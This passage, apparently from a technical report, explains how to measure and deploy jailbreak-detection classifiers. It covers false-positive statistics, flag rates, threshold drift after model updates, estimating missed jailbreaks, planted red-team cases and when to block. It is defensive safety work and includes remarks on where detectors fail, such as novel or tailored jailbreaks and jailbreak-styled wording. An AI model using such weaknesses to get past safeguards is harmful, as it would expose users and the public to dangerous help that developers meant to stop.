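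Across random draws of the example bank, with the test prompts held fixed, MTK's recall on SAA in Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The settings that MTK's developers released ranked first or second by average AUROC among 50 random draws on every model. The researchers draw no conclusion about how that happened, but a result from one released configuration may well be better than what another developer would get by building the same detector.

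The study tested small, open models, while commercial services use larger models and often larger classifiers. Each source had 500 evaluation prompts, so the measured false-positive rates are rough, particularly at the 1% target, where the internal detectors flagged between 2 and 10 prompts. The attacks were published prompts from people who had not tried to evade these detectors. The recall figures therefore don't transfer to another service. Curated thresholds will probably fail on other services too, because the failure comes from a difference between two kinds of harmless prompt and appeared in all five methods.

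### Collections of difficult harmless prompts

Some test collections have the opposite fault and contain mostly harmless prompts that look harmful. Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* used 150 such prompts to audit five classifiers from different companies: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. The audit treats each classifier as a statistical test that starts by assuming a prompt is harmless and rejects that assumption by flagging it. A false positive is then a Type I error, and a proper test guarantees a maximum rate for these errors. None of the five classifiers came with such a guarantee, and at their default thresholds they flagged between 5% and 92% of paraphrases of the harmless prompts.

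Punjabi proposes giving each prompt its own threshold, based on how the classifier scores paraphrases of that prompt. The method guarantees a maximum false-positive rate if a harmless prompt is no more likely than its own paraphrases to get a high score. In the audit, it lowered the false-positive rates to between 11% and 23%. But detection on JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests, fell from 36–100% to 10–42%, with four of the five classifiers detecting 10–14%. The recalibrated classifiers flagged harmless prompts about as often, so a flag from one of those four would be almost no evidence of a jailbreak.

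*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) had already found similar weaknesses in commercial products. It introduced the BELLS benchmark, which covers three jailbreak families and eleven categories of harm, and compared five specialised products with general-purpose language models given a very simple instruction to classify each request. The general models consistently did better, and the paper concluded that none of the five products was good enough for high-stakes use.

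A year later, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. The best specialised systems now matched the best general models on plain harmful requests, with both detecting 93% to 96%. On jailbreaks the specialised systems still lagged, mainly because of false positives. When the researchers put harmless requests into jailbreak-style wording, the median specialised system flagged 50.4% of them and the median general model 14.2%. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. The paper attributes this to specialised detectors reacting more to the form of a jailbreak than to what the user is asking for.

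These rates don't predict the error rates on live traffic, though they would be unworkable there. Few people with a harmless question disguise it as a jailbreak, and Waibl and colleagues say they did not test real deployment traffic. A developer who wants to find jailbreak attempts as well as successes might also want these disguised questions flagged.

The same caution applies to test sets that match harmless prompts to harmful ones by subject. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs 417 harmful prompts with 417 harmless ones on the same topics. This is a good test of whether a filter can tell a dangerous request from a legitimate one about the same subject, but the false-positive rate it produces applies to a service where every harmless user asks about dangerous subjects.

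Synthetic test prompts can distort recall too. In an early run by Waibl and colleagues, a small model from the company Mistral scored about 97%, far ahead of the other systems. The researchers suspected this was because another Mistral model had written many of the test prompts. After they had a different model reword those prompts, the small model's score dropped to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. A developer who uses a language model to write test jailbreaks should therefore avoid using them to test a classifier from the same model family.

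### How many conversations a test needs

Even a representative sample has to be large to show that a false-positive rate is low. Suppose the true rate is F and the developer tests n harmless conversations, chosen independently. The chance that the classifier flags none of them is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nF) when F is small. This chance falls to 5% when nF equals ln 20, or about 3. So if the classifier flags none of the n conversations, the developer can say with 95% confidence that F is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

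| Harmless conversations tested, none flagged | Highest plausible false-positive rate | False positives a day on the example service at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 60,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

A test on 500 prompts therefore cannot show that a rate is below 0.6%, even if the classifier makes no errors. Published results often look more precise than they are. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.00% for the JBShield detector on 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. The true rate on such prompts could be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, the example service would have 30,000 false positives a day.

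When the classifier flags some of the harmless conversations, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 for one flag, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. In the same tests, GradSafe flagged 3 of 1,805 harmless prompts, a rate of 0.17%, so the upper bound is 7.8 ÷ 1,805, or 0.43%.

An upper bound may be enough to reject a classifier, but a developer planning a review team wants an estimate. The standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so 100 false positives give the rate to within about 20% either way (two standard errors). If the false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000, collecting that many takes 100,000 harmless conversations. If it is 1 in 100,000, it takes 10 million, which is a full day of the example service's traffic.

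Setting the threshold also requires a large sample. With 1,000 harmless conversations and a target false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold depends on the single highest-scoring conversation. With 10,000, it depends on about the tenth highest score, which varies much less from sample to sample.

These figures assume that the conversations are independent. An automated account might send thousands of nearly identical messages, and a sample of 300,000 conversations that included many of these would be only as informative as a much smaller independent sample. The developer can reduce the problem by sampling from many accounts over several weeks.

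Measuring recall takes fewer examples, because recall is not a tiny number. About 100 varied jailbreaks from a family are enough to measure recall on that family to within 10 percentage points. Several of the families that Tehabsim and colleagues tested were smaller. In one, MTK caught 14 of 19 prompts on Llama 2, a recall of 74%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 91%. Near-copies of one jailbreak add little information, as with near-copies of a harmless message. A test set of known jailbreaks also cannot measure recall on novel ones.

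### Use the flag rate on live traffic

A developer can show that a classifier has a very low false-positive rate without having people check most of the 300,000 conversations by hand, which would be impractical. Successful jailbreaks are so rare that nearly all live traffic is harmless. The developer can run the classifier on live traffic without letting it act on the results, often called a shadow deployment, and record the flag rate, which is the share of all conversations it flags.

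In the notation used for precision, with R for recall, F for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate,

flag rate = R × b + F × (1 − b)

The flag rate is therefore higher than the false-positive rate by b × (R − F), which can never be more than the base rate, b. On the example service, the classifier flags 10,085 of 10 million conversations, a flag rate of 0.10085%, and its false-positive rate is 0.1%. If successful jailbreaks were ten times as common as assumed, the flag rate would be 0.1085%, still close to the false-positive rate. The developer can therefore use the flag rate to estimate the false-positive rate, knowing only that the base rate is far below the flag rate. As long as the classifier flags successful jailbreaks more often than other conversations, the false-positive rate can't be higher than the flag rate.

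The flag count was a poor guide to how many jailbreaks succeed, but because jailbreaks are so rare, nearly all flags are false positives, and the share of traffic flagged is a good estimate of the false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues recorded a rate of this kind on production traffic, 0.05%, down from 0.38% for an earlier system. The estimate uses all of the traffic and doesn't require anyone to read conversations. On the example service, one day's count gives the rate to within about 2% of its value.

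The developer can set the threshold the same way, at the score that 0.1% of recent conversations exceed. Some of those conversations will be successful jailbreaks, but at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, jailbreaks make up at most 1% of them, too few to affect the threshold much.

The flag rate stops being a good estimate of the false-positive rate when the false-positive rate is nearly as low as the base rate. If the false-positive rate fell to 1 in 100,000 with the same recall, there would be 85 true positives and 100 false positives a day, so the flag rate would be nearly twice the false-positive rate. With so few flags, people could read them all and count the false positives directly.

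*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring AI agents, warns that allow and block rates are not in themselves estimates of false-positive or false-negative rates. Estimating those error rates requires examples with known labels or independently judged samples. The flag rate can approximate the false-positive rate only if there is separate evidence that positives are rare, and it gives no information about recall.

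Whether positives are rare also depends on whether the developer counts failed jailbreak attempts as positives. Suppose the example service had 10,000 failed attempts a day and the classifier flagged half of them, making up about half of all flags. If only successful jailbreaks count as positives, those 5,000 flags are false positives and the false-positive rate is 0.1%. If failed attempts count too, about 5,000 false positives remain and the rate is about 0.05%. The flag rate is the same under both definitions, but it is close to the false-positive rate only under the first. Reviewers can estimate how many flags are failed attempts by reading a random sample of a few hundred flags.

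### Measure again after the model changes

A correct measurement can go out of date quickly. If the classifier uses the model's internal activity, updating the model changes the classifier's input even when users behave as before. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on public language models, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and replaced each model with its next version while keeping the probe and threshold fixed.

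They made nine comparisons that mostly covered updates from a base model to a chat model, and the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight. In another nine, mostly updates from one chat model to another, it at least doubled in two and at least halved in one. The two groups also differed in how the probes took in the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

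AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in each of the 18 comparisons, so it did not reveal the problem. Harmful prompts still ranked above harmless ones about as well as before, but the scores had moved relative to the fixed threshold. Testing only on jailbreaks could also have misled a developer. When the first Mistral chat model replaced its base model, recall at the old threshold on one set of test prompts rose from 40% to 79%, which would look like an improvement to anyone who did not know that the false-positive rate had risen many times over.

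Shire and Kim repaired the threshold by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and setting a new 1% threshold on their scores. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target, with no new labels. However, their stored prompts came from the same collections as their test prompts. Storing curated prompts would restore the correct rate for curated prompts, but the rate on live traffic could still be several times the target. The stored set should be a recent sample of the service's own conversations.

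Text-only classifiers don't depend on the model's internal activity, but their false-positive rate can still change when the traffic does, for example after a launch in a new country. Tracking the flag rate daily would show a large change of either kind.

### What a measurement should state

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the false-positive rate that a detector actually produces on realistic traffic, together with its recall on each family at a stated target, and treating AUROC as a supplement. Someone judging a jailbreak screen needs a few more details to check the figures and apply them to a particular service:

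- the source of the harmless conversations, their dates, and how the developer sampled them
- the versions of the classifier and of the model it protects
- the threshold, and the separate set of conversations that the developer used to choose it
- the unit that the classifier scores (a prompt, an exchange or a whole conversation) and the definition of a positive
- the number of conversations tested and the number flagged, as well as the percentage
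- recall at the same threshold for each jailbreak family, with the number of distinct jailbreaks in each

An adequate statement for the example service could be short, as this one with invented figures shows. Over one week, the developer ran the classifier in shadow mode on a random sample of 1 million conversations, using a threshold set on the previous week's traffic. It flagged 1,010 of them, or 0.101%, with a 95% interval of 0.095% to 0.107%. Reviewers read 200 randomly chosen flags and confirmed two successful jailbreaks. At the same threshold, the classifier caught 405 of 450 recorded jailbreaks from 15 families. In its worst family, it caught 18 of 30. A manager could use the upper end of the interval to plan for about 10,700 flags a day.

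## Estimate how many real jailbreaks there are and how many are missed

The example service's 100 successful jailbreaks a day, and the 15 that its classifier misses, are assumptions. A real developer has to estimate both, because precision depends on the number of successful jailbreaks, and the number missed measures how often users get help that the model should have refused without being flagged. Both are harder to estimate than the false-positive rate because successful jailbreaks are rare and the missed ones could be anywhere in the unflagged traffic.

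### Public evidence on how common jailbreaks are

Most public evidence comes from free chatbots that researchers offered in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for permission to release the conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) collected another million from a site where visitors could try 25 models. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labelled about 10,000 opening messages to Vicuna, an open model. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) pooled six collections, including WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and conversations from two DEF CON hacker conferences.

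| Collection | Dates | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 30 March to 12 April 2023 | Opening messages that researchers labelled as jailbreak attempts | 1.75% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | Conversations in which OpenAI's moderation filter flagged any message | 5.4% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, GPT-4 only | April to August 2023 | Conversations in which the same filter flagged a reply from GPT-4 | 1.5% |
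| WildChat | April 2023 to April 2024 | User messages that at least one of two toxicity filters flagged | 10.5% |
| Six pooled collections | Mostly 2023 and 2024 | Conversations with toxic text from both the user and the model | 1.6% |

All of these shares are more than a thousand times the example service's assumed base rate, but none of them is a rate of successful jailbreaks. In ToxicChat, people did look specifically for jailbreaks, but they labelled the user's message whether or not the model complied. *CourtGuard* (2026), which audited the labels, points out that they can conflict with a verdict on the whole conversation when the model refused.

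The other counts rely on automatic filters for toxic text. Zheng and colleagues called a conversation a successful jailbreak if the filter flagged a model reply at any point, and Creo and colleagues required toxic text from both the user and the model, regardless of what the user intended. Either rule could count an explicit story that the model was willing to write, and might miss a calm, accurate answer about making a nerve agent, since a harmful answer can use neutral language, as Mu (2026) notes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. Much of what the filters caught was sexual, including 62% of the flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 89% of the user messages that OpenAI's filter flagged in WildChat. A developer that counts erotica as a violation will have a very different base rate from one that counts only help with weapons.

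Zhao and colleagues came closer to counting actual jailbreaks by searching WildChat for seven well-known jailbreak prompts, many of them exact copies from social media. They found 9,845 uses. A filter flagged between 16% and 71% of the replies, depending on the prompt, for a total of roughly 5,100 apparent successes, or about one for every 200 conversations in the collection. At most 1,300 of the 205,000 users were responsible, so a few persistent people can account for much of a service's total.

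The visitors to these sites were also unusual. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) argues that anonymous public platforms attract more jailbreak attempts than commercial ones. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes LMSYS-Chat-1M as a set of evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models and tend to put adversarial prompts early. The model affects the rate at least as much as the visitors do. On the site behind that dataset, the filter flagged replies in 0.18% of conversations with Llama-2-13B-chat and in 21.6% of those with Vicuna-33B. Some of that gap may come from differences in who chose each model, but a rate that varies a hundredfold within one site can't be applied to another service with newer models and stronger safeguards.

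Developers publish less, but Anthropic releases half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans. It banned 1.1 million accounts from July to December 2024, with 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals (Anthropic, 2025). It banned 690,000 from January to June 2025 (Anthropic, 2025, August update) and 1.45 million in the second half of that year. These bans cover every kind of policy violation, and the figures count accounts instead of conversations. They also include only the violators Anthropic caught, so a rise or fall could come from a change in misuse or in detection.

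No public figure gives the share of a commercial service's conversations that are successful jailbreaks. The 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on Anthropic's traffic is probably the nearest, but it also includes conversations that weren't successful jailbreaks. Outside researchers can't measure the share themselves because privacy restrictions keep them from testing on providers' traffic (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *JailbreaksOverTime*). Simulated traffic isn't a full substitute. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses simulated deployments to estimate how often its models misbehave, but that the estimates lose resolution as the behaviour becomes rarer. Each developer therefore has to estimate the share from its own conversations.

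### Random sampling and labelling mistakes

The simplest method is to draw conversations at random, label each one, and report the share that are successful jailbreaks. At the example service's base rate, a sample of 100,000 conversations would contain one success on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none. The review team, reading 500 a day, would need 200 days to label that sample. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, the developer would need a sample with 100 successes, which means labelling a full day's traffic.

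A language model can label 100,000 conversations, but its false positives can far outnumber the real jailbreaks. If the sample contains one successful jailbreak and the model wrongly marks 0.1% of the other conversations as successful jailbreaks, it would report about 100 false cases along with the real one. The estimated base rate would then be about 100 times too high.

Pinterest faces the same problem when it uses a language model to label a daily sample of posts and estimate what share of views go to prohibited content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) shows that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a labeller with a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about as many false detections as real ones. Missed violations matter much less, because a labeller that misses 10% of them lowers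 the estimate by only about 10%, however rare they are. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts to minimise false positives first, while keeping recall above a set minimum. Jailbreaks can be far rarer than Pinterest's violations. If 1 in 100,000 conversations contained a jailbreak, keeping false detections to a tenth of the real ones would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in a million.

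Current jailbreak judges, the language-model systems that decide whether an attack worked, are nowhere near that on the responses researchers test them on. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report on FAR.AI's tests of four frontier models, describes a judge that scores each response on whether it complies with the harmful request, whether it stays relevant to the attacker's goal, and how much of a list of harmful details it contains. A response counts as a successful jailbreak only if it passes all three tests. On 600 responses that people had labelled, the judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

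These rates come from attacks on harmful topics. The false-positive rate should be much lower on ordinary chat, where most users never ask for anything harmful, although Timm and colleagues did not measure it. But live traffic also includes failed attempts. If the example service had 10,000 of them a day, as in an earlier illustration, a judge with a 2.3% false-positive rate would wrongly count 230 as successes. It would also find 76 of the 100 real jailbreaks, for a total of 306, about three times the true number.

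In the same test, the judge reported two successful jailbreaks among the 100 responses sampled from GPT-5.5, but there were none. Anyone who relied on the judge alone would have put the model's failure rate at 2%.

Human labels are also imperfect. Two people who labelled the same responses in that test agreed often but not always (Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Reviewers then rechecked the 84 responses on which the judge and the human disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and changed 18 of the human labels. This lowered the judge's measured false-positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3% and its miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. Nobody rechecked the responses on which the judge and the human agreed, so the review could only make the judge look better, and any mistakes they shared remain in the data.

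Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses, running five of them on the same language model so that differences would reflect the method. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Its false-positive rates were 5.8% on one set and 3.9% on the other. A judge from the JailbreakBench project, which gives a single overall verdict, had a precision of 64.7% on the set where 73 of 330 responses were successes, so more than a third of the successes it reported were wrong. Successes were about 20,000 times as common in that set as in the example service. Mu cautions that both sets came from research groups that had also proposed one of the judges, and that both are only in English.

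The conversations a judge flags are candidates that people have to confirm, so the number flagged is not an estimate of how many jailbreaks succeeded.

### Correcting the flag rate for known errors

A developer might hope to avoid reading conversations by subtracting the expected false positives from the flag rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, does this. It is the flag-rate equation from earlier, solved for the base rate:

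estimated base rate = (flag rate − F) ÷ (R − F)

On the example service, the flag rate is 0.100849%, the false-positive rate F is 0.1% and recall R is 85%. The formula therefore gives a jailbreak rate of 0.000849% ÷ 84.9%, or 1 in 100,000, which is the true rate.

The answer is right only because F is exactly right. The 85 true positives are less than 1% of the flags, so a small error in F would change the answer a lot.

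| Developer's estimate of F | Estimated successful jailbreaks a day |
|---|---|
| 0.090% | 1,278 |
| 0.099% | 218 |
| 0.100% (the true value) | 100 |
| 0.101% | −18 |
| 0.110% | −1,078 |

The estimate is about 13 times the true number of jailbreaks if the developer's figure for F is 10% too low, and negative if it is 10% too high. An error of 1% in F is enough to double the estimate or make it negative.

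To estimate the base rate to within 20%, the developer would need to know F to within about 0.17% of its value. That would take about 1.4 million false positives from 1.4 billion conversations known not to be successful jailbreaks, or about 140 days of the service's traffic. Using the flag rate as F is easier but doesn't help, because the formula then subtracts the flag rate from itself and returns zero.

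An error in recall changes the estimate far less. If true recall were 70% instead of 85%, the estimate would be too low by less than a fifth.

The formula works well when true positives are common compared with false positives. Dobi and colleagues normally report Pinterest's uncorrected figure, and apply the correction once the labeller's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. On the example service, the false-positive rate is 99% of the flag rate, far too high for the correction to be reliable.

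Reviewers can estimate by hand how many successful jailbreaks the classifier catches, which the subtraction can't do. If they read 500 randomly chosen flags a day, they will confirm about four successful jailbreaks daily, or about 126 in 15,000 flags after 30 days. That puts the number the classifier catches at 85 a day, give or take about 18%. Reviewing flags doesn't show how many it misses.

### Look for misses in the unflagged traffic

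The example service misses 15 jailbreaks a day among 9,989,915 unflagged conversations. Reviewers who read 500 of those conversations at random each day would find a missed jailbreak about every 1,330 days, or more than three and a half years. Six of the 15 use novel techniques, and finding one of those would take even longer.

Finding no misses in a sample of unflagged conversations only loosely limits how many there could be. If reviewers spent their entire budget on unflagged conversations, leaving no time to read flagged ones, they would read 182,500 in a year. If they found no successful jailbreaks, by the 3/n rule there could still be up to 164 misses a day, and the classifier's recall could be as low as 34%.

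A judge can make this search practical if people check the conversations it marks. Suppose a judge labels a million random unflagged conversations, about as many as Pinterest's system labels each day, and wrongly marks 0.1% of them as jailbreaks. Reviewers could read the resulting 1,000 candidates in two days. If the judge misses 23.6% of successful jailbreaks, as in FAR.AI's test, its search is equivalent to a perfect search of 764,000 conversations. If reviewers then found no real jailbreaks, the upper limit on misses would be about 39 a day. At a false-positive rate of 2.3%, reviewers would need 46 days to read 23,000 candidates. The limit also assumes that the judge recognises jailbreaks the classifier missed at least as well as it recognises others, which may be optimistic.

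The developer can also use the classifier's own scores to decide where to look. Misses are probably more common among conversations that scored just below the threshold than among those with very low scores. In score-band sampling, the developer divides the unflagged traffic into bands by score, reads many conversations from the high bands and fewer from the low ones, and weights the results to undo the uneven sampling:

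estimated misses = sum over bands of (conversations in the band × misses found ÷ conversations read)

The spread of misses in this table is invented, like the other figures for the example service.

| Score band | Conversations a day | Misses a day | Days of reading per miss found, at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Middle | 900,000 | 3 | 600 |
| Lowest | 8,989,915 | 2 | About 9,000 |

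Suppose that over 200 days the reviewers read 80,000 conversations from the highest band and 10,000 from each of the others. They would expect to find eight misses in the highest band, which gives a weighted estimate of 10 misses a day. Chance alone could put that estimate anywhere from about 4 to 20, but it is far more informative than 200 days of reading random conversations, which would probably find no misses.

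The estimate is least reliable for the lower bands. Reviewers would have about a 3% chance of finding any misses in the middle band and 0.2% in the lowest, so the estimate would almost always leave out the five misses in those two bands. A single miss found in the lowest band, or a single conversation mislabeled as one, would add 899 misses a day to the estimate because of its weight. The method is correct on average, but a particular estimate will usually be somewhat too low and very occasionally far too high. The jailbreaks it leaves out are the ones the classifier rates as harmless, and these are likely to include novel techniques.

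Pinterest uses a smoother version of the same idea, which Dobi and colleagues describe. A post's chance of entering the daily sample rises with its number of views and its risk score. A small constant keeps that chance above zero for every post. The score affects only which posts the labeller sees, because the weights remove its influence from the estimate. Over a year of daily runs, the share of violating posts in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as with sampling by views alone.

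The researchers also tested how strongly sampling should favor high-scoring items, using a simulation in which 0.5% of items were violations. Sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score produced an interval 2.9 times as wide as proportional sampling did, because a few heavily weighted items dominated the result. With less accurate scores, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the interval widened by up to 63%. A developer with a poor classifier can therefore still use its scores for sampling, as long as every conversation has some chance of selection and the developer reports the interval.

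When Lin and colleagues built ToxicChat, they saved work by treating 4,668 of their first 7,599 messages as harmless without reading them, because an automatic filter gave those messages low scores. In a trial, this shortcut would have missed only 1 of 48 toxic messages, so it was reasonable for a data set where about 7% of messages are toxic. Using it to look for missed jailbreaks would be a serious mistake, because the developer would assume without checking that the low-scoring conversations contain none.

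### Compare two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is called capture–recapture, and a developer can do the same with two jailbreak detectors. Suppose, in a separate example, that detector A finds 60 confirmed successful jailbreaks and detector B finds 40, with 30 on both lists. A found 30 of B's 40, or 75%. If A is equally good at finding all the others, its 60 are 75% of the total, and the total is 80:

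estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = 60 × 40 ÷ 30 = 80

The two lists together contain 70 different jailbreaks, so both detectors missed an estimated 10 others. With counts this small, chance alone makes the total uncertain by about 10 either way.

The calculation assumes that the detectors succeed and fail independently, which is rarely true. The same jailbreaks tend to be easy or hard for both to detect, particularly if the same team trained them on the same examples. Suppose there are 100 real jailbreaks. Independent detectors with recalls of 60% and 40% would have about 24 finds in common, and the formula would correctly give 100. If they have 30 in common because both tend to catch the easy cases, it gives 80. The estimate also leaves out any jailbreaks that neither detector could ever find. A total from two similar detectors is therefore better treated as a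 minimum.

False positives cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. Suppose the example service ran a second classifier with the same error rates as its first and independent mistakes. Each would flag about 10,085 conversations, and about 82 would be on both lists, 72 of them successful jailbreaks and 10 of them false alarms. Putting the raw flags into the formula would give 1.2 million jailbreaks a day. People therefore have to confirm the jailbreaks first, but only among one classifier's flags, since the developer can then look up how many of the confirmed jailbreaks the other classifier flagged. At a precision of 0.84%, confirming 40 jailbreaks would still mean reviewing about 4,800 flags, or nearly ten days of the review budget.

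Toxic messages in WildChat provide a real example, and they are common enough for the numbers to be stable. Zhao and colleagues used two filters on user messages. Detoxify flagged 8.12%, OpenAI's filter flagged 6.05%, and both flagged the same 3.73%. The formula gives 8.12 × 6.05 ÷ 3.73, or about 13.2% toxic, compared with the 10.5% that at least one filter flagged. This implies that Detoxify caught 62% of toxic messages and OpenAI's filter caught 46%. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one filter had flagged and found that most were toxic. The ones that weren't toxic inflate the estimate, while any blind spots that the filters share lower it, and we can't tell from the data which effect is larger.

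The second detector should therefore work as differently from the first as possible, even if it is less accurate. Piet and colleagues built such a pair. One is a classifier that reads the user's prompt and retrains itself regularly. The other, which they call active monitoring, ignores how a prompt is worded and tests whether the suspected jailbreak also gets a model to answer other harmful questions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and the retrained classifier missed 0.2%. But active monitoring caught some unfamiliar types of attack that the classifier missed, and comparing two similar classifiers would not have revealed those.

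User reports would make a poor second list for jailbreaks, because someone whose jailbreak worked has little reason to report it. Even at Pinterest, where viewers can report what other people post, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and measured prevalence.

### Plant known jailbreaks

A developer can also measure recall by planting known jailbreaks in the traffic and counting how many the classifier flags. Red-teamers send successful jailbreaks through the ordinary product from test accounts, and the developer records which conversations are theirs. Planted cases test the whole system, including things an offline test skips, such as whether the classifier runs on every product and whether reviewers recognise a jailbreak. An offline test would not have revealed the gap in Anthropic's screening that Constantin reported.

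The developer can also measure reviewers' errors by planting failed attempts and harmless conversations in their queue. If reviewers know that some cases are planted but not which ones, they also have a reason to stay alert when 118 of every 119 flags are false. The developer has to remove the planted cases from its counts of real jailbreaks and make sure that the test accounts don't trigger bans or reports to outside bodies.

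Planted cases include only jailbreaks the developer already knows, so they can overstate the classifier's recall. On the example service, they would give a recall of 90%, the rate for known techniques. Dividing the 85 true positives by 0.9 gives an estimate of 94 successful jailbreaks a day, or 9 misses instead of the actual 15. The error grows with the share of novel jailbreaks. If 50 of the 100 successes used novel techniques, the classifier would flag 65 jailbreaks, 45 known and 20 novel. The developer would estimate 72 successes and 7 misses, when the classifier had missed 35.

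A better test is to plant techniques that the classifier has never seen. The developer can leave a whole jailbreak family out of the training data and plant only that family, or freeze a copy of the classifier and test it on jailbreaks that appear later. Piet and colleagues ran a test similar to the second. They trained a detector on the first month of timestamped jailbreaks from 2023 and did not update it. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

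That decline is mild compared with the 60% of novel jailbreaks that the example classifier is assumed to miss. The jailbreaks in their data were general-purpose prompts that people had written and shared, and the researchers found that these changed slowly. They also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. Someone who designs a new technique to get past a particular classifier would probably succeed more often, so recall on later examples of familiar kinds is likely an upper limit on recall for novel jailbreaks.

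## Decide what a flag should trigger

The example service's classifier flags about 118 other conversations for every successful jailbreak it catches. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the service does with them. Closing 118 accounts by mistake to stop one jailbreak would be hard to defend, but storing 118 harmless conversations for a few weeks would probably bother fewer people.

### Possible actions and who pays for mistakes

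The most direct action is to block the reply. When the flag is wrong, a user with a harmless request loses an answer and some time. If the service shows that it blocked the request, the user can rephrase it, complain or go elsewhere, so most of these mistakes are easy to recover from. They do more harm when the user needs the answer urgently, or when a program is sending the requests and one blocked reply halts a long job.

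Passing a flagged request to a weaker model makes false positives less harmful, because the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. The developer pays to run the second model, and the protection works only if that model can't or won't give the dangerous help.

Storing the conversation for review doesn't interrupt the user. The developer pays for the reviewer's time, and the user loses some privacy, usually without knowing it. The developer can delete the stored copy later, but can't undo the fact that a stranger read it. Review happens too late to stop the flagged reply, though it can stop later ones.

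Closing the account is the hardest action to undo. The user may lose saved work, paid access or a product that depends on the model. An appeal can reopen the account, but it can't make up for the lost weeks. Some users who lose an account by mistake never appeal, so Anthropic's published counts of appeals and reversals leave them out.

### The cost rule

A developer can decide whether to block by comparing the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the chance that a flagged conversation is a successful jailbreak, W the cost of wrongly blocking any other conversation, and M the cost of letting a successful jailbreak through. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and not blocking has an expected cost of p × M. Blocking is cheaper when

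p × M > (1 − p) × W

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (W + M) > W, so the developer should block when

p > W ÷ (W + M)

If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong block, the cut-off for blocking is a 1 ÷ 1,001 chance that a flag is real, or about 0.1%. In the example service, 0.84% of flags are real, so blocking them is worthwhile. If a miss does only 100 times as much harm, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%, and blocking every flag does more harm than good. Blocking breaks even when a miss does about 118 times as much harm as a wrong block, because there are about 118 false positives per true positive.

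A screen with low precision can therefore still be useful. Axelsson's worry about ignored alarms doesn't apply to an automatic block, which doesn't need anyone's attention. This table gives the example service's total daily loss under three policies, counting each wrong block as 1 unit.

| Policy | Wrong blocks | Misses | Cost if a miss costs 1,000 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
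| Never block | 0 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Block every flag | 10,000 | 15 | 25,000 | 11,500 |
| Block only the highest-scoring flags | 1,000 | 60 | 61,000 | 7,000 |

The last row uses the stricter threshold from earlier, at which the classifier flags 40 successful jailbreaks and 1,000 other conversations. This policy has the lowest total loss when a miss is weighted 100, because the 0.84% precision is an average over two different groups of flags. Of the highest-scoring flags, 3.8% are successful jailbreaks, well above the 1% cut-off. The remaining flags contain 45 successful jailbreaks and about 9,000 other conversations, a rate of 0.5%, below the cut-off. The developer should therefore apply the rule to groups of flags with similar scores, rather than to all flags at once.

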